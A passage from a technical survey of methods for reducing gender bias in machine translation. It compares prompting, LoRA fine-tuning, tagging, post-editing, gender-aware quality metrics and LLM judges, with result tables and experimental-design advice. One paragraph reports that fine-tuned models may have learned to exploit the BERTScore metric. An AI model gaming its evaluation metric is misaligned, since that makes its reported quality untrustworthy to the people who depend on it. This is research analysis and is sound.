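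| Phi 4 14B | 48.0% | 47.2–50.3% |
| LLaMAntino 8B | 38.1% | 28.9–46.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.4% | 31.1–34.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 32.4% | 31.1–33.5% |
| Velvet 14B | 31.0% | 26.7–34.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.9% | 26.8–32.4% |

GPT-4.1 reached 89.07% with the short English instruction but no more than 75.3% with any other prompt. The long guidelines raised LLaMAntino's score by about 16 points and lowered Qwen3 32B's by about 10, so no one prompt suited every model. GPT-4o may judge GPT-4.1 leniently because both come from OpenAI, but that probably wouldn't explain a 25-point lead. The smaller Qwen3 models had BERTScores of about 0.96 because they barely changed the sentences.

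Piergentili and colleagues then fine-tuned six of the models, all with 8 or 14 billion parameters. They used LoRA, a cheap method that leaves the original weights fixed and adds the product of two small trained matrices to a large one:

W′ = W + (α / r) BA

W is an original weight matrix, and B and A are the new matrices. The rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and α scales the change. The researchers set both r and α to 32. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains 16.8 million weights, while B and A together contain about 262,000.

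After training on 162,778 sentence pairs, four of the six models neutralised more sentences than Llama 3.3 70B did with its best prompt. With prompts alone, none of the six had neutralised more than 50.3% of sentences. This is stronger evidence for fine-tuning than the schwa experiment, because the researchers tested the same models both ways and the prompts already worked to some extent. However, fine-tuning again used far more examples than prompting. Piergentili and colleagues still describe matching GPT-4.1 with open models as a goal for future work.

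### The cost of filtering the training data

The models trained on all the pairs preserved meaning less well than the prompted Llama 3.3 70B. Their BERTScores were much lower, and they sometimes added unrelated content. One possible reason is that the training pairs were made for a classifier that distinguishes neutral sentences from gendered ones. Language models had helped generate them from a dictionary of masculine, feminine and neutral expressions. Because a classifier looks at one sentence at a time, the two sentences in a pair did not have to mean the same thing.

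To remove mismatched pairs, Piergentili and colleagues kept only the half of the training pairs with the highest BERTScores, 81,389 pairs scoring at least 0.944. Models trained on this half still preserved meaning within the human range, but their output was much less gender-neutral than that of models trained on the full set. LLaMAntino and Phi 4 neutralised fewer sentences after training on this half than they had on average when prompted.

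The filter does not reliably distinguish pairs whose meaning has drifted from pairs that needed a thorough rewrite, since both can score lower than a pair in which a single word changes. The cutoff was also strict enough to exclude a professional rewrite with the average score of 0.933. Training on the remaining pairs therefore probably led the models to change as little as possible.

The researchers suspect that the models also learned to exploit BERTScore. They scored the outputs again with BARTScore, which is based on the probability another language model assigns to the text. The rank correlation between the two metrics was 0.907 for models trained on the full set, but only 0.679 for models trained on the filtered set. This drop is weak evidence of exploitation because the filtered models' outputs clustered near the top of the scale, where small differences can reorder the ranking. A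 better filter would check neutrality and meaning separately, and accept larger changes in wording when the sentence requires them.

### Supplying the missing noun in French

French writers can often avoid a masculine plural by using a collective noun, whose grammatical gender does not depend on the people in the group. For example, *les lecteurs assidus* ("avid readers") becomes *le lectorat assidu* ("the avid readership"). In *GeNRe*, Doyen and Todirascu (2025) compiled a dictionary of 315 collective nouns and tested several ways of making this change in 500 sentences. They measured word error rate, which is the number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to match a manually written reference, divided by the reference's length in words.

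| | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Original sentence, unchanged | 12.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus, general instruction | 12.3% |
| T5-small, fine-tuned | 5.5% |
| M2M100, fine-tuned | 5.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus, told which noun to use | 4.5% |
| Rule-based program with the dictionary | 3.8–4.0% |

With a general instruction, Claude's output was about as far from the reference as the original sentence was. Claude often chose nouns that did not fit, such as *négoce* ("trade") for *marchands* ("merchants"). The measure somewhat overstates the failure because it also penalises acceptable nouns that differ from the reference. When the prompt named the collective noun, Claude did better than both fine-tuned models, whose training sentences had been rewritten by the rule-based program and contained its mistakes.

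Claude could already handle the grammar and needed only the right noun, which a dictionary could supply without training. Asking it to correct the rule-based program's output worked less well and raised the error rate to 10.1%. Claude sometimes replaced a correct collective noun with a masculine plural.

### Offering several translations

A user who knows the people in a text may prefer to choose among gendered translations. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* describes a model trained to provide them. For "The secretary was angry with the boss", it produces one Spanish sentence containing both forms:

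> (El secretario / La secretaria) estaba (enojado / enojada) con (el jefe / la jefa).

The model also links each pair of forms to an English noun. Because *enojado* and *enojada* ("angry") are linked to "secretary", a program can match *la secretaria* with *enojada* rather than *enojado*. A sentence that mentions two people has four possible translations, and one that mentions n people has 2ⁿ, but the model has to write only one sentence.

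The researchers needed masculine and feminine versions of many existing translations as training data. They tried producing these by fine-tuning a translation model called M2M and by prompting GPT-3.5 with six examples. Neither method was consistently better. The gap in BLEU between the masculine and feminine versions was smaller with GPT-3.5 in German, Spanish and French, and smaller with M2M in Portuguese and Russian. In Russian, GPT-3.5 produced alternatives for only 58% of the sentences that needed them, compared with 89% for M2M. The researchers used M2M for the full dataset because GPT-3.5 would have cost too much.

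Training on this data reduced the BLEU gap in Spanish from 10.4 points to 1.0 without lowering general translation quality. Quality fell slightly, by 0.3 to 0.7 BLEU, in four of the other five languages. The model produces only masculine and feminine forms.

Users can also request neutral versions in a prompt. In *GENDEROUS*, Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems (2025) asked GPT-4o to translate 30 short sentences, such as "The assistant finished the work", with "all the possible alternatives in terms of gender".

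| | Versions per sentence | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 2.4 | 47% | 50% | 1% |
| German | 3.8 | 29% | 29% | 16% |
| Spanish | 2.6 | 43% | 39% | 4% |
| Dutch | 2.7 | 7% | 36% | 54% |

The remaining versions contained errors, inclusive forms or both genders at once. When simply asked to translate a larger set of similar sentences, GPT-4o had used masculine forms in about 77% of its Greek, German and Spanish translations. Asking for alternatives therefore largely balanced the two genders. The share of neutral versions varied much more by language. Most Dutch job titles can refer to people of any gender, while GPT-4o found almost no neutral wording in Greek. It also suggested different kinds of neutral form from one sentence to the next. EuroLLM 9B, a smaller model, mostly returned incomplete translations, English text or nothing.

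Google, Microsoft, DeepL, Amazon and Apple have begun to offer such choices through features that rewrite translations in a different gender (Měchura, 2026, *The past and future of Fairslator*). *Towards Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation* (Piergentili, 2026) also recommends giving users control, based on work with an Italian e-learning company.

### Reasoning models from Italian into German

Training that has nothing to do with gender can also make a prompt for neutral language more effective. Di Natale, Schlutter and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Gender*, gave the same prompt to DeepSeek-V3 and to DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason before it answers. The prompt asked for German translations that include people of all genders. The 272 Italian sentences came from legal and administrative texts, and each contained a word for a person in one of twelve forms. The table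 shows how often the German word was non-binary, meaning neutral or explicitly inclusive, for some of these forms:

| Form in the Italian source | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both genders, *il lavoratore o la lavoratrice* ("the worker") | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Same noun for both genders, *paziente* ("patient") | 36.7% | 80.0% |
| Collective noun, *cittadinanza* ("citizenry") | 80.0% | 84.0% |
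| Schwa, *lə lavoratorə* | 43.3% | 83.3% |
| Asterisk, *lavorator\** | 70.0% | 90.0% |
| All twelve forms | 50.7% | 74.6% |

Reasoning helped least with collective nouns, which usually have a neutral German equivalent, and most with forms that were unfamiliar or had to be reworded. For *il revisore o la revisora unica* ("the sole auditor", in both genders), V3 also named both genders in German, while R1 wrote *die revisionsführende Person* ("the person conducting the audit"). Both models occasionally mistranslated schwa forms, rendering *professionistə* ("professional") as *Beruf* ("profession"). Each form appeared in only 20 to 30 sentences, so the individual rows are less reliable than the total.

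R1 was no better than V3 at handling gender consistently within a sentence. The rest of the sentence matched the approach used for the main word in 86.4% of R1's translations and 88.6% of V3's, but the difference was not statistically significant. For example, R1 wrote *die Kandidat:in*, which combines a feminine article with an inclusive noun. The schwa rewriters made similar agreement errors, so neither fine-tuning nor reasoning reliably makes every dependent word agree with a neutral form.

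### Model size, training data and unfamiliar forms

Prompting for neutral language generally works better in larger models, though not in proportion to size. Qwen3 14B did no better than Qwen3 8B, and neither the 7-billion-parameter version of BLOOMZ nor the smaller one wrote a single correct schwa. Size mattered less after fine-tuning. IT5, the smallest model that Mainardi and colleagues trained, performed best, perhaps because it was the only one built specifically for Italian.

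The amount of training data is a poor guide to its value. About 2,000 handwritten pairs were enough to teach IT5 most uses of the schwa, whereas training on a set some 70 times as large taught neutral wording but also led to invented content. However, neutral wording is the harder task because it can require rewriting the whole sentence, while writing with the schwa mostly means changing one ending at a time.

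This difference may matter more than how familiar the forms are. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025) reports on four prompted models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Of the analysed outputs, 46% of those meant to contain new endings were fully inclusive, compared with 6% of those meant to be neutral in standard Italian. Half of the few successes in standard Italian relied on *persona* ("person"). But the models also put 40% of the new endings on unrelated words or words that were already neutral, apparently because they had not learned where the endings belong. Fine-tuned IT5 made fewer such mistakes than prompted Ministral (a mis-generation score of 16.1, compared with 25.5), but a person would still need to check its output.

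## Testing whether two methods add up

A developer who fine-tunes a model still has to prompt it, so the practical question is often how much one method adds to the other. Comparing fine-tuning with prompting, as the studies of neutral Italian did, cannot answer this. A claim about the combination needs a test with four arms, in which every arm translates the same sentences:

| | Plain prompt | Gender prompt |
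|---|---|---|
| Model without curated data | Neither | Prompt only |
| Model with curated data | Data only | Both |

The interaction measures how far the combined result departs from the sum of the two separate gains:

interaction = both − data only − prompt only + neither

If the interaction is zero, the prompt helps both models equally, and the methods add up. If it is negative, the prompt helps less after the training, and if it is positive, the prompt helps more.

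The "neither" arm should use the same model fine-tuned on an equal number of ordinary examples, rather than a model with no fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can improve gender accuracy even without curated data, as it did for TowerInstruct, and a baseline without it would make that improvement look like an effect of the curated data. Likewise, if the gender prompt contains worked examples, the plain prompt should contain as many, because examples alone can change accuracy.

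### An invented example

The following accuracies are made up. The odds are the number of correct forms for each incorrect one, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| | Gender accuracy | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60% | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| Data only | 75% | 3.0 | 1.10 |
| Prompt only | 80% | 4.0 | 1.39 |
| Both | 88% | 7.3 | 1.99 |

In percentage points, the interaction is 88 − 75 − 80 + 60 = −7. The prompt adds 20 points to the original model but only 13 to the trained one, so the methods seem to interfere with each other.

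In log-odds, the interaction is close to zero, at 1.99 − 1.10 − 1.39 + 0.41, or about −0.09. The curated data doubles the odds, and the prompt multiplies them by about 2.7. If both effects held in full, the odds would be 8 and the accuracy 88.9%, less than one point above the actual result. The combined gain in accuracy is therefore smaller than the sum of the separate gains mostly because of a ceiling effect. The trained model makes only 25 errors per 100 sentences, compared with 40 for the original, so the prompt has fewer errors left to correct.

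Percentage points suit a developer deciding whether the second method is worth adding. Using the curated data along with the prompt would correct 80 more sentences in every 1,000 than the prompt alone, whatever the reason for the shortfall. Log-odds suit testing whether one method weakens the other inside the model, because defaults and cues roughly add on that scale. But log-odds can exaggerate small changes near 100%. Going from 99% to 99.5% roughly doubles the odds but corrects only five more sentences in 1,000.

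Some conclusions don't depend on the scale. If the combination had scored 78%, below the 80% for the prompt alone, adding the curated data would have made the results worse on either scale.

An interaction is also harder to measure precisely than a single accuracy, because it contains the random error of all four arms. With 1,000 sentences, the 95% margin of error is about 2.7 points for an accuracy of 75% but about 5 points for the interaction in this example. In log-odds, the interaction's margin is about 0.3, so a study of this size could not distinguish an interaction of −0.09 from zero. These interaction margins treat the arms as independent samples, but all four arms translate the same sentences. Resampling the sentences, with each sentence's four results kept together, would usually give a narrower margin. It would not capture the variation between training runs, which can only be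 measured by repeating the fine-tuning.

### Overlap between training and testing

If the curated data and the test sentences come from the same templates, the trained model will score close to 100% with or without the gender prompt, and the prompt will appear to add nothing. On ordinary text, where the training helps less, the prompt might add a lot. Just leaving WinoMT's professions out of the training sentences lowered the accuracy of Saunders and Byrne's model.

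Prompts can overlap with a test too. In Sant and colleagues' study, the worked examples had the same structure as WinoMT's sentences. If the training data and the prompt both imitate the test, they will tend to correct the same easy sentences and leave the same hard ones wrong. This also makes the interaction more negative than it would be on other text.

Reusing the wording of a prompt tends to have the opposite effect, making the combination look unusually strong. If every training example carries the instruction that the researchers later use in the test, the trained model has already processed it thousands of times, while the instruction is new to the original model. The result is valid for a company that will always use that exact instruction, but it is little evidence of how well the combination works for other users, because fine-tuning can make a model less responsive to instructions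 it was not trained on. A study should therefore test several wordings that do not appear in the training data, and the researchers should choose them before seeing the test results.

### Losses that an average hides

TowerInstruct was more accurate than TowerBase overall but less accurate for men, which Manna and colleagues call a redistribution rather than a uniform improvement. The same thing can happen in a four-arm test. Here is one way to divide the invented accuracies between equal numbers of men and women:

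| | Women | Men | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 35% | 85% | 60% |
| Data only | 65% | 85% | 75% |
| Prompt only | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Both | 91% | 85% | 88% |

Average accuracy shows almost no interaction in log-odds, but the interaction is +0.23 for women and −0.46 for men. Accuracy for men also falls from 90% with the prompt alone to 85% with both the prompt and the curated data, which the average does not show. Delta G and delta S can reveal such shifts, but separate accuracies for women and men are easier to interpret.

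An accuracy score may also leave out many translations. Lee and colleagues found that word matching left at least 20% of each test set unscored. Prompts and training can change a model's word choice, so the four arms may be scored on different sentences. Researchers should report the share of translations scored in each arm. Comparing the arms on only the sentences scored in all four would show whether these differences affect the results.

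### Sentences whose gender is open

When the source doesn't specify a gender, gender accuracy can't be measured. The useful figures are then the shares of masculine, feminine and neutral translations, much as Rescigno and colleagues counted them.

For these sentences, combining two methods may be worse than using one, even if their effects add up perfectly. Suppose a model translates 85% of people whose gender is ambiguous as men, and curated data or a prompt can each bring this down to 60%. If the effects add up in log-odds, the combination will bring it down to about 28%, replacing the masculine bias left by either method with a larger feminine one.

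### Quality metrics that score masculine forms higher

Researchers usually check that a remedy has not damaged translation quality, often with a metric such as COMET. If the metric scores masculine forms higher, a model that starts using more feminine forms will seem to have gotten worse.

*Watching the Watchers* tested eleven metrics that work without a reference translation, including four language models prompted to score translations. In both the CometKiwi family and the language models, the preference for masculine forms in ambiguous sentences grew with the size of the metric. Developers also use such metrics to select training data. At a typical cutoff of 0.8, the largest CometKiwi metric kept 75% of the masculine Italian translations of ambiguous sentences but only 63% of the feminine ones, although professional translators had written both.

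More context can reduce errors without reducing gender bias. When the clue to a person's gender was in the previous sentence, giving one CometKiwi metric a translation of that sentence reduced its error rate from 28% to 19%. But errors fell mainly for men, and the error rate for women became nearly seven times that for men.

A gap in scores between genders does not always come from bias in the metric. In their French study, Jourdan and colleagues found that, for every model, BLEU and COMET scores were highest for sentences about men and lowest for inclusive ones. BLEU is not trained, so a learned bias toward masculine forms cannot explain its result.

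### FairQE

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *FairQE*, describe a way to correct such a metric. Their system adds a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to an existing metric and works in four steps:

1. The language model looks for gender clues and decides whether the source leaves each person's gender open.
2. It rewrites the translation in the other genders, changing only the gendered words.
3. The metric scores all the versions. The language model separately scores the original translation, with instructions to penalise a wrong gender but not to let gender affect the score when the source leaves it open.
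4. A formula combines the two scores.

The formula gives the language model more influence when the metric appears more biased:

B = 5 × (ambiguous bias + explicit bias)

w = B / (1 + B)

final score = w × language model's score + (1 − w) × metric's score

Ambiguous bias is the difference between the metric's highest and lowest scores for versions that differ only in gender. Explicit bias is how much higher the metric scores a version with the wrong gender than one with the right gender. If the versions of an ambiguous sentence score 0.80 and 0.76, B is 0.2 and w is about 0.17, so the metric still determines most of the final score.

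Here are some of the results with CometKiwi 22 as the metric. The middle column is GPT-4.1-mini with an ordinary scoring prompt.

| | CometKiwi 22 | GPT-4.1-mini | FairQE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine score / masculine score, Spanish | 0.983 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Feminine score / masculine score, French | 0.978 | 0.966 | 0.986 |
| Neutral score / gendered score, Spanish | 0.969 | 0.980 | 0.969 |
| Neutral score / gendered score, German | 0.974 | 0.982 | 0.980 |
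| Right gender scored higher, Arabic | 95.0% | 88.5% | 97.3% |
| Right gender scored higher, Hindi | 55.3% | 72.0% | 74.0% |

The first four rows concern ambiguous sources. A ratio of 1 means that the metric treats feminine and masculine forms equally, and FairQE came closer to 1 than either alternative. Neutral translations should score at least as high as gendered ones, but they still scored lower, and in Spanish FairQE barely changed this, so a study of neutral translation could not rely on FairQE to measure quality. For English–German, the average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.743 to 0.812, although GPT-4.1-mini alone reached 0.830.

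An average ratio near 1 can also hide preferences in individual sentences. In Spanish, the ratio varied about as much from sentence to sentence with FairQE as with CometKiwi 22 alone (standard deviations of 0.035 and 0.033). With a larger CometKiwi metric, FairQE overcorrected in German, moving the ratio from 0.991 to 1.022.

One failure came from the first step. For a Spanish translation about "all those adventurers", the language model detected the gender clue when the translation used the feminine *aventureras* but not when it used the masculine *aventureros*. FairQE therefore raised only the feminine score, from 0.747 to 0.842, and left the masculine score at 0.761. The model may have missed the clue with *aventureros* because the Spanish masculine plural can also refer to a mixed group.

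The instruction to disregard gender was not enough by itself. Using only the language model's score from the third step gave an average ratio of 0.983 across six languages, compared with 0.985 for CometKiwi 22 and 0.994 for the full system.

### Language models as judges

Replacing the metric with a language model does not solve the problem. Jang and colleagues found that o3, a stronger OpenAI model, was only slightly closer to equal treatment than GPT-4.1-mini. A judge can also look fair because it does not detect gender. In *Watching the Watchers*, GPT-4o gave the right and wrong versions the same score in 38% of cases where the clue to gender was in the previous sentence, and Mistral 7B did so in 85%.

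Evidence from other tasks is mixed. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 18 LLM judges compare pairs of answers, then added a statement such as "I am a woman" to the better answer. This overturned between 8.9% and 35.2% of the previously correct verdicts. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) labelled one answer as written by a man and the other by a woman, then swapped the labels. The swap shifted the verdicts of six judges by no more than six points, in no consistent direction.

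The first design may partly measure a reaction to any irrelevant personal statement, since only one answer contains one. Its main figure also leaves out verdicts that changed from wrong to right. Across all the biases tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, so some of the effect may be ordinary inconsistency. The second design avoids these problems but used only 100 pairs per dataset, too few to detect a small bias reliably. In both designs, gender was a fact about the author, whereas a translation judge has to assess gendered words in the text.

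Judges that look for bias directly can raise many false alarms. Sayeedi, Alam and colleagues (2025), in *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?*, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with human annotators on translations, mostly into English, that might contain gender, cultural or other biases. Gemini flagged 299 of the 313 translations that the annotators considered biased, but also 552 that they considered unbiased. Savoldi and colleagues report much better results on the narrower task of judging whether a translation is neutral, though GPT-4o's accuracy varied by language, from 96% in Spanish to 89% in German and Greek.

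Such errors affect the interaction in a predictable way. Let r be the share of real errors that a judge catches, and f the share of correct translations that it wrongly flags:

measured error rate = f + (r − f) × true error rate

If r and f are the same in all four arms, the first f cancels out of the interaction, and the measured interaction is the true one multiplied by r − f. With r at 95% and f at 15%, an interaction of −7 points would appear as −5.6. If the false alarm rate differs between arms, for instance because one prompt produces unusual neutral wording, the judge's errors can create an apparent interaction where none exists. Human labels on a sample from every arm would reveal such a difference.

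### What a convincing study would report

- The results of all four arms on the same sentences, and the interaction in both percentage points and log-odds, with margins of error and repeated training runs.
- Separate accuracies for men and women and for stereotypical and anti-stereotypical roles, with the share of sentences scored in each arm.
- The shares of masculine, feminine and neutral forms where the source leaves gender open.
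- Results on texts unrelated to the training data and the prompt's examples, with several prompt wordings that the training did not include.
- Translation quality according to a metric that the researchers have tested for gender bias, along with human judgments from each arm.

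## Systems that combine training with gender cues at translation time

Training can teach a model how to respond to a cue about gender, and a user or another program can then supply the cue with each new text. Systems that work this way differ in what decides a person's gender and in what writes the matching forms:

| Kind of system | What decides the gender | What writes the forms |
|---|---|---|
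| Tags | A list of names or a separate classifier | A translator trained to read tags |
| Correction | A label taken from the source, or a style guide | A second model, which edits the finished translation |
| Written reasoning | The translating model | The same model |
| Speech with a choice of gender | The speaker's choice or voice | A speech model trained on corrected translations |
| Inclusive guidelines | The guidelines in the prompt | A model trained on inclusive text |

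Most studies of these systems don't test all four conditions (neither method, curated data only, prompts only, and both). They can show that a system works, but they often can't show how much each part contributes.

### Tags that a translator learns to read

Tran and colleagues found that a large language model can make some use of a gender tag without special training. An older translation model was not trained on such tags, so a developer first has to fine-tune it on tagged sentences.

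Corral and Saralegi (2022), in *Gender Bias Mitigation for NMT Involving Genderless Languages*, did this for translation from Basque into Spanish. In Basque, usually only a name or a word such as "mother" shows whether *erizain* ("nurse") should become *enfermero* or *enfermera*. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect the opening sentences of Spanish Wikipedia biographies, about 42,000 for each gender.
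2. Translate them into Basque with the original model. The Spanish side keeps the correct forms that people wrote.
3. Label every Basque word with 1 for a man's name, 2 for a woman's and 0 for anything else. *Mikelek erizain izan nahi du* ("Mikel wants to be a nurse") becomes 1 0 0 0 0.
4. Fine-tune the model on these pairs, mixed with ten times as much ordinary text to protect its general quality.

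When the system translates, a program adds the labels from a list of names. Anyone can extend this list without training the model again.

The researchers also fine-tuned a model on the same biographies without the labels. These are the results for job titles in a separate set of 100 biography sentences per gender:

| | Women, correct | Women, masculine form | Men, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.8% | 25.9% | 95.2% |
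| Biographies, no tags | 76.6% | 15.8% | 95.8% |
| Biographies with tags | 92.4% | 1.9% | 95.8% |

The balanced data raised accuracy for women by 10.8 points, and the tags added another 15.8. BLEU on general text hardly changed. The tags probably helped so much because they supplied information the model lacked. Most of the errors Corral and Saralegi inspected in similar models without tags involved foreign names, for which the models used masculine forms by default.

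The comparison lacks an arm with tags but no curated data. The original model cannot use tags, so this arm would need a model fine-tuned on ordinary, unbalanced sentences with tags. Without this arm, the results show that adding tags improves on balanced data alone, but not whether tags would help without it.

Tags did not help this model with sentences about two people. It still gave women a masculine job title in 50.0% of cases, compared with 50.7% for the original model. The biography sentences describe one person each, so the model had no examples of two tags in one sentence. Another model, trained on tagged templates that included sentences about two people, made no errors on this test. The test used the same names and occupations as that model's training data, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how it would perform on ordinary text. The comparison does suggest that a model needs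 examples to learn which tag belongs to which job.

*Mitigating Gender Bias in English to Romanian Machine Translation* (2026) replaces the list of names with a language model fine-tuned to infer the gender of the people in an English sentence and insert a tag for each relevant word. A translation model fine-tuned on tagged text then produces the Romanian translation. *EnRoGend*, a dataset made for this work, pairs each tagged English noun with a Romanian translation in the matching gender.

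The system's gender accuracy was more than 40 percentage points higher than a baseline translation system's on both WinoMT and WinoGender, a similar test built around occupations and pronouns. The baseline lacked the classifier, the tags and the extra training, so the gain reflects their combined effect. The classifier's errors also limit the system's accuracy, because a translator trained to follow tags will tend to follow wrong ones too.

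### Why tags failed in Ukrainian

Tags can also make a model worse. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in English-Ukrainian Machine Translation Models*, Ivanovs, Welsh and Selenica (2026) fine-tuned two older translation models, OPUS-MT and mBART, on 1,287 sentence pairs that mention professions. A script put one tag, "female", "male" or "neutral", at the start of each English sentence, depending on which gendered words the sentence contained.

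The test combined 81 occupations with ten templates, of which two were about Anne, two were about Tom, and six did not specify a gender. Two Ukrainian speakers labelled the gender of every translation. The table also includes a second remedy, in which a language model corrected the output of the original translation models.

| | "Anne is a ..." | "Anne is an experienced ..." | "Tom is a ..." | All ten templates |
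|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT, original | 13.6% | 37.0% | 91.4% | 76.4% |
| OPUS-MT, tags | 19.8% | 4.9% | 95.1% | 77.6% |
| OPUS-MT, corrected | 79.0% | 58.0% | 93.8% | 84.6% |
| mBART, original | 42.0% | 58.0% | 91.4% | 81.8% |
| mBART, tags | 8.6% | 0.0% | 97.5% | 77.5% |
| mBART, corrected | 82.7% | 70.4% | 95.1% | 86.9% |

Most of the damage doesn't show in the last column. Its scores count masculine forms as correct wherever the English leaves gender open, because masculine is the usual default in Ukrainian. A system that used masculine forms for everyone would score 80%, higher than either tagged model.

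The name "Anne" was on the script's list of female words, so a missing tag is unlikely to explain the result. The training pairs are a more likely cause. In one pair, the English sentence is "What's her teacher's name?", which the script tagged as female because of "her". The Ukrainian translation uses *vchytelia*, a masculine form of "teacher". The tag refers to the person whose teacher it is, but the model is trained on a female tag paired with a masculine job title. The list of male words also included "soldier" and "carpenter", so a sentence could be tagged male just for mentioning either job.

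Correct tags may also have harmed training. The Ukrainian sentences came from an existing collection, and Ukrainian often uses masculine job titles for women. If the translation of "My mother is a doctor" uses the masculine *likar* rather than the feminine *likarka*, that example trains the model to ignore the tag.

Ivanovs and colleagues suggest that the training set was too small and that the tags conflicted with patterns from pretraining. Size alone is a weak explanation, since Saunders and Byrne achieved large gains with 388 sentences. Every job title in their set matched the pronoun in gender. The Basque and Romanian training data likewise paired each tag with the correct form.

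The study did not fine-tune the models on the same sentences without tags, so it cannot separate the effect of the tags from that of the sentences. Results on "Jessie is a poor ...", where the name fits a man or a woman, hint that the sentences were the problem. mBART's share of masculine translations there rose from 65.4% to 96.3%. The models seem to have learned to treat job titles as masculine regardless of the tag. Fine-tuning also lowered BLEU by 14 points for OPUS-MT and 27 for mBART, although COMET changed by at most about one point.

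### Correcting the finished translation

The corrections in the table came from Lapa, a Ukrainian language model based on Google's Gemma 3. Lapa's prompt contained the translation, the gender of the source sentence, and an instruction to put the occupation in that gender without changing the sentence structure. Neither model was trained on data curated for gender, so this is a "prompt only" arm in which the prompt goes to a second model. No arm applied the correction to the output of the tagged models.

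Correction raised mBART's overall accuracy from 81.8% to 86.9%. The whole improvement came from the sentences about Anne, a fifth of the test, where average accuracy rose from 50% to 77%. Lapa had less success where the stereotype was stronger. After correction, mBART's translations were right for 87.0% of women in jobs that people associate with women, but for only 62.9% of women in jobs associated with men. Stating the gender did not fully override the two models' defaults.

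These accuracies also overstate how often the translations were fully correct. The annotators labelled a sentence as feminine if its job title, adjective or verb was feminine, so *dosvidchenoiu naukovtsem* ("experienced scientist"), which has a feminine adjective and a masculine noun, counted as correct for Anne. Ivanovs and colleagues saw such mismatches in the corrected output.

Correction can also change parts of a translation that were right. *Implementing Gender-Inclusivity in MT Output using Automatic Post-Editing with LLMs* (Nunziatini and Diego, 2024) tested correction on a technology company's texts, which DeepL, a commercial translation system, had translated into Spanish. Linguists found gender problems, such as masculine words for "customer" and "developer", in 140 of 200 segments. With a prompt based on inclusive style guides, GPT-4 fixed every problem in almost 80% of these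 segments when the prompt was in English and in 74% when it was in Spanish. PaLM 2, a Google model, left problems in almost half of them.

But both models sometimes switched from a formal to an informal tone, which the prompt had not requested and the client's style guide did not allow. Saunders and Byrne's rescoring method avoids such side effects because it can change only gender forms. A language model can also replace a masculine noun with a neutral phrase, but a person then has to check the rest of the sentence. This study, too, tested prompting without curated training.

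### Training on written reasoning

A model can also learn to produce its own cues. Sant and colleagues had prompted Llama 2 to identify whom each pronoun refers to. *Linguistic Knowledge-Infused Fine-Tuning for Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, which shares three authors with that study, puts the reasoning in the training data instead. The researchers used LoRA to train models to first identify the people whose gender matters and the words that reveal it, and then translate, all without a special prompt.

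They tested Mistral 7B, a general model, and SalamandraTA 7B, a translation model, on MT-GenEval. From English into Spanish, the training raised gender accuracy by 15 percentage points and reduced the gap between the genders by 27 points. Results in Catalan were similar, and Mistral improved more than SalamandraTA.

Together, the two figures suggest who benefited. If the gap is the difference in accuracy between equal numbers of men and women, and w and m are their gains in points, then

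(w + m) / 2 = 15

w − m = 27

This gives a gain of 28.5 points for women and 1.5 for men, so the improvement for women would not have made results worse for men.

The gain could come from the reasoning or from further training on translations with correct gender forms. To tell which, a study would need to test a model fine-tuned on the same translations without the reasoning. It would also need to test the original model with a reasoning prompt, to show whether training achieves anything a prompt cannot.

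### Speech translation with a choice of gender

In speech translation, the speaker's voice may suggest whether "I am a teacher" should become *soy profesor* or *soy profesora*, or the speaker can state a preference. Bansal, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems*, describe a system built at Microsoft that turns English speech directly into Spanish or Italian text. A prompted language model corrects its training data:

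1. Start with about 90 million recorded utterances, whose translations came from Microsoft's own translation service and were mostly masculine.
2. Keep those that contain a word such as "I" or "my", about 19% of the total, and sample 2 million of them, half from women.
3. Have GPT-4 write a masculine and a feminine version of each translation, changing only words that refer to the speaker.
4. Fine-tune the speech model on the corrected translations, with one-fifth ordinary data to prevent forgetting.

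When the prompt included ten worked examples and written reasoning, GPT-4 used the right gendered forms for the speaker in 94% of Spanish cases and 93% of Italian cases. Without the reasoning, it sometimes changed the gender of other people in the sentence.

Bansal and colleagues trained two versions of the system. One always infers gender from the voice. The other has masculine, feminine and automatic modes, and uses the voice only in automatic mode. To keep the masculine and feminine modes from depending on the voice, they also trained this version on men's recordings paired with feminine translations and women's recordings paired with masculine ones.

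An additional term in the training loss helps the model detect gender in the audio:

L = α L₁ + (1 − α) L₂

L₁ is the error in predicting the speaker's labelled gender from the model's internal representation of the sound, and L₂ is the ordinary translation loss. The researchers set α to 0.1, so the translation loss still counted for most of the total.

The table shows accuracy on sentences in which the speaker's gender affects the translation but the English words do not reveal it:

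| | Spanish, masculine | Spanish, feminine | Italian, masculine | Italian, feminine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.6% | 10.1% | 96.6% | 8.8% |
| Voice only | 96.9% | 87.1% | 96.1% | 84.7% |
| Three modes, automatic | 91.1% | 81.1% | 90.4% | 80.6% |
| Three modes, gender chosen | 90.2% | 89.1% | 88.2% | 87.5% |

The first three rows compare masculine forms for men with feminine forms for women. In the last row, every speaker received both a masculine and a feminine translation, whatever their voice. The scores leave out the gendered words (fewer than 20%) that the system translated differently from the reference.

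The corrected data produced the largest change. The original model had access to the same voices but used masculine forms for nearly everyone, because its training translations did. Adding the modes made the automatic setting four to six points less accurate. Choosing the gender recovered part of this loss, but average accuracy was still about two points below the voice-only version in both languages.

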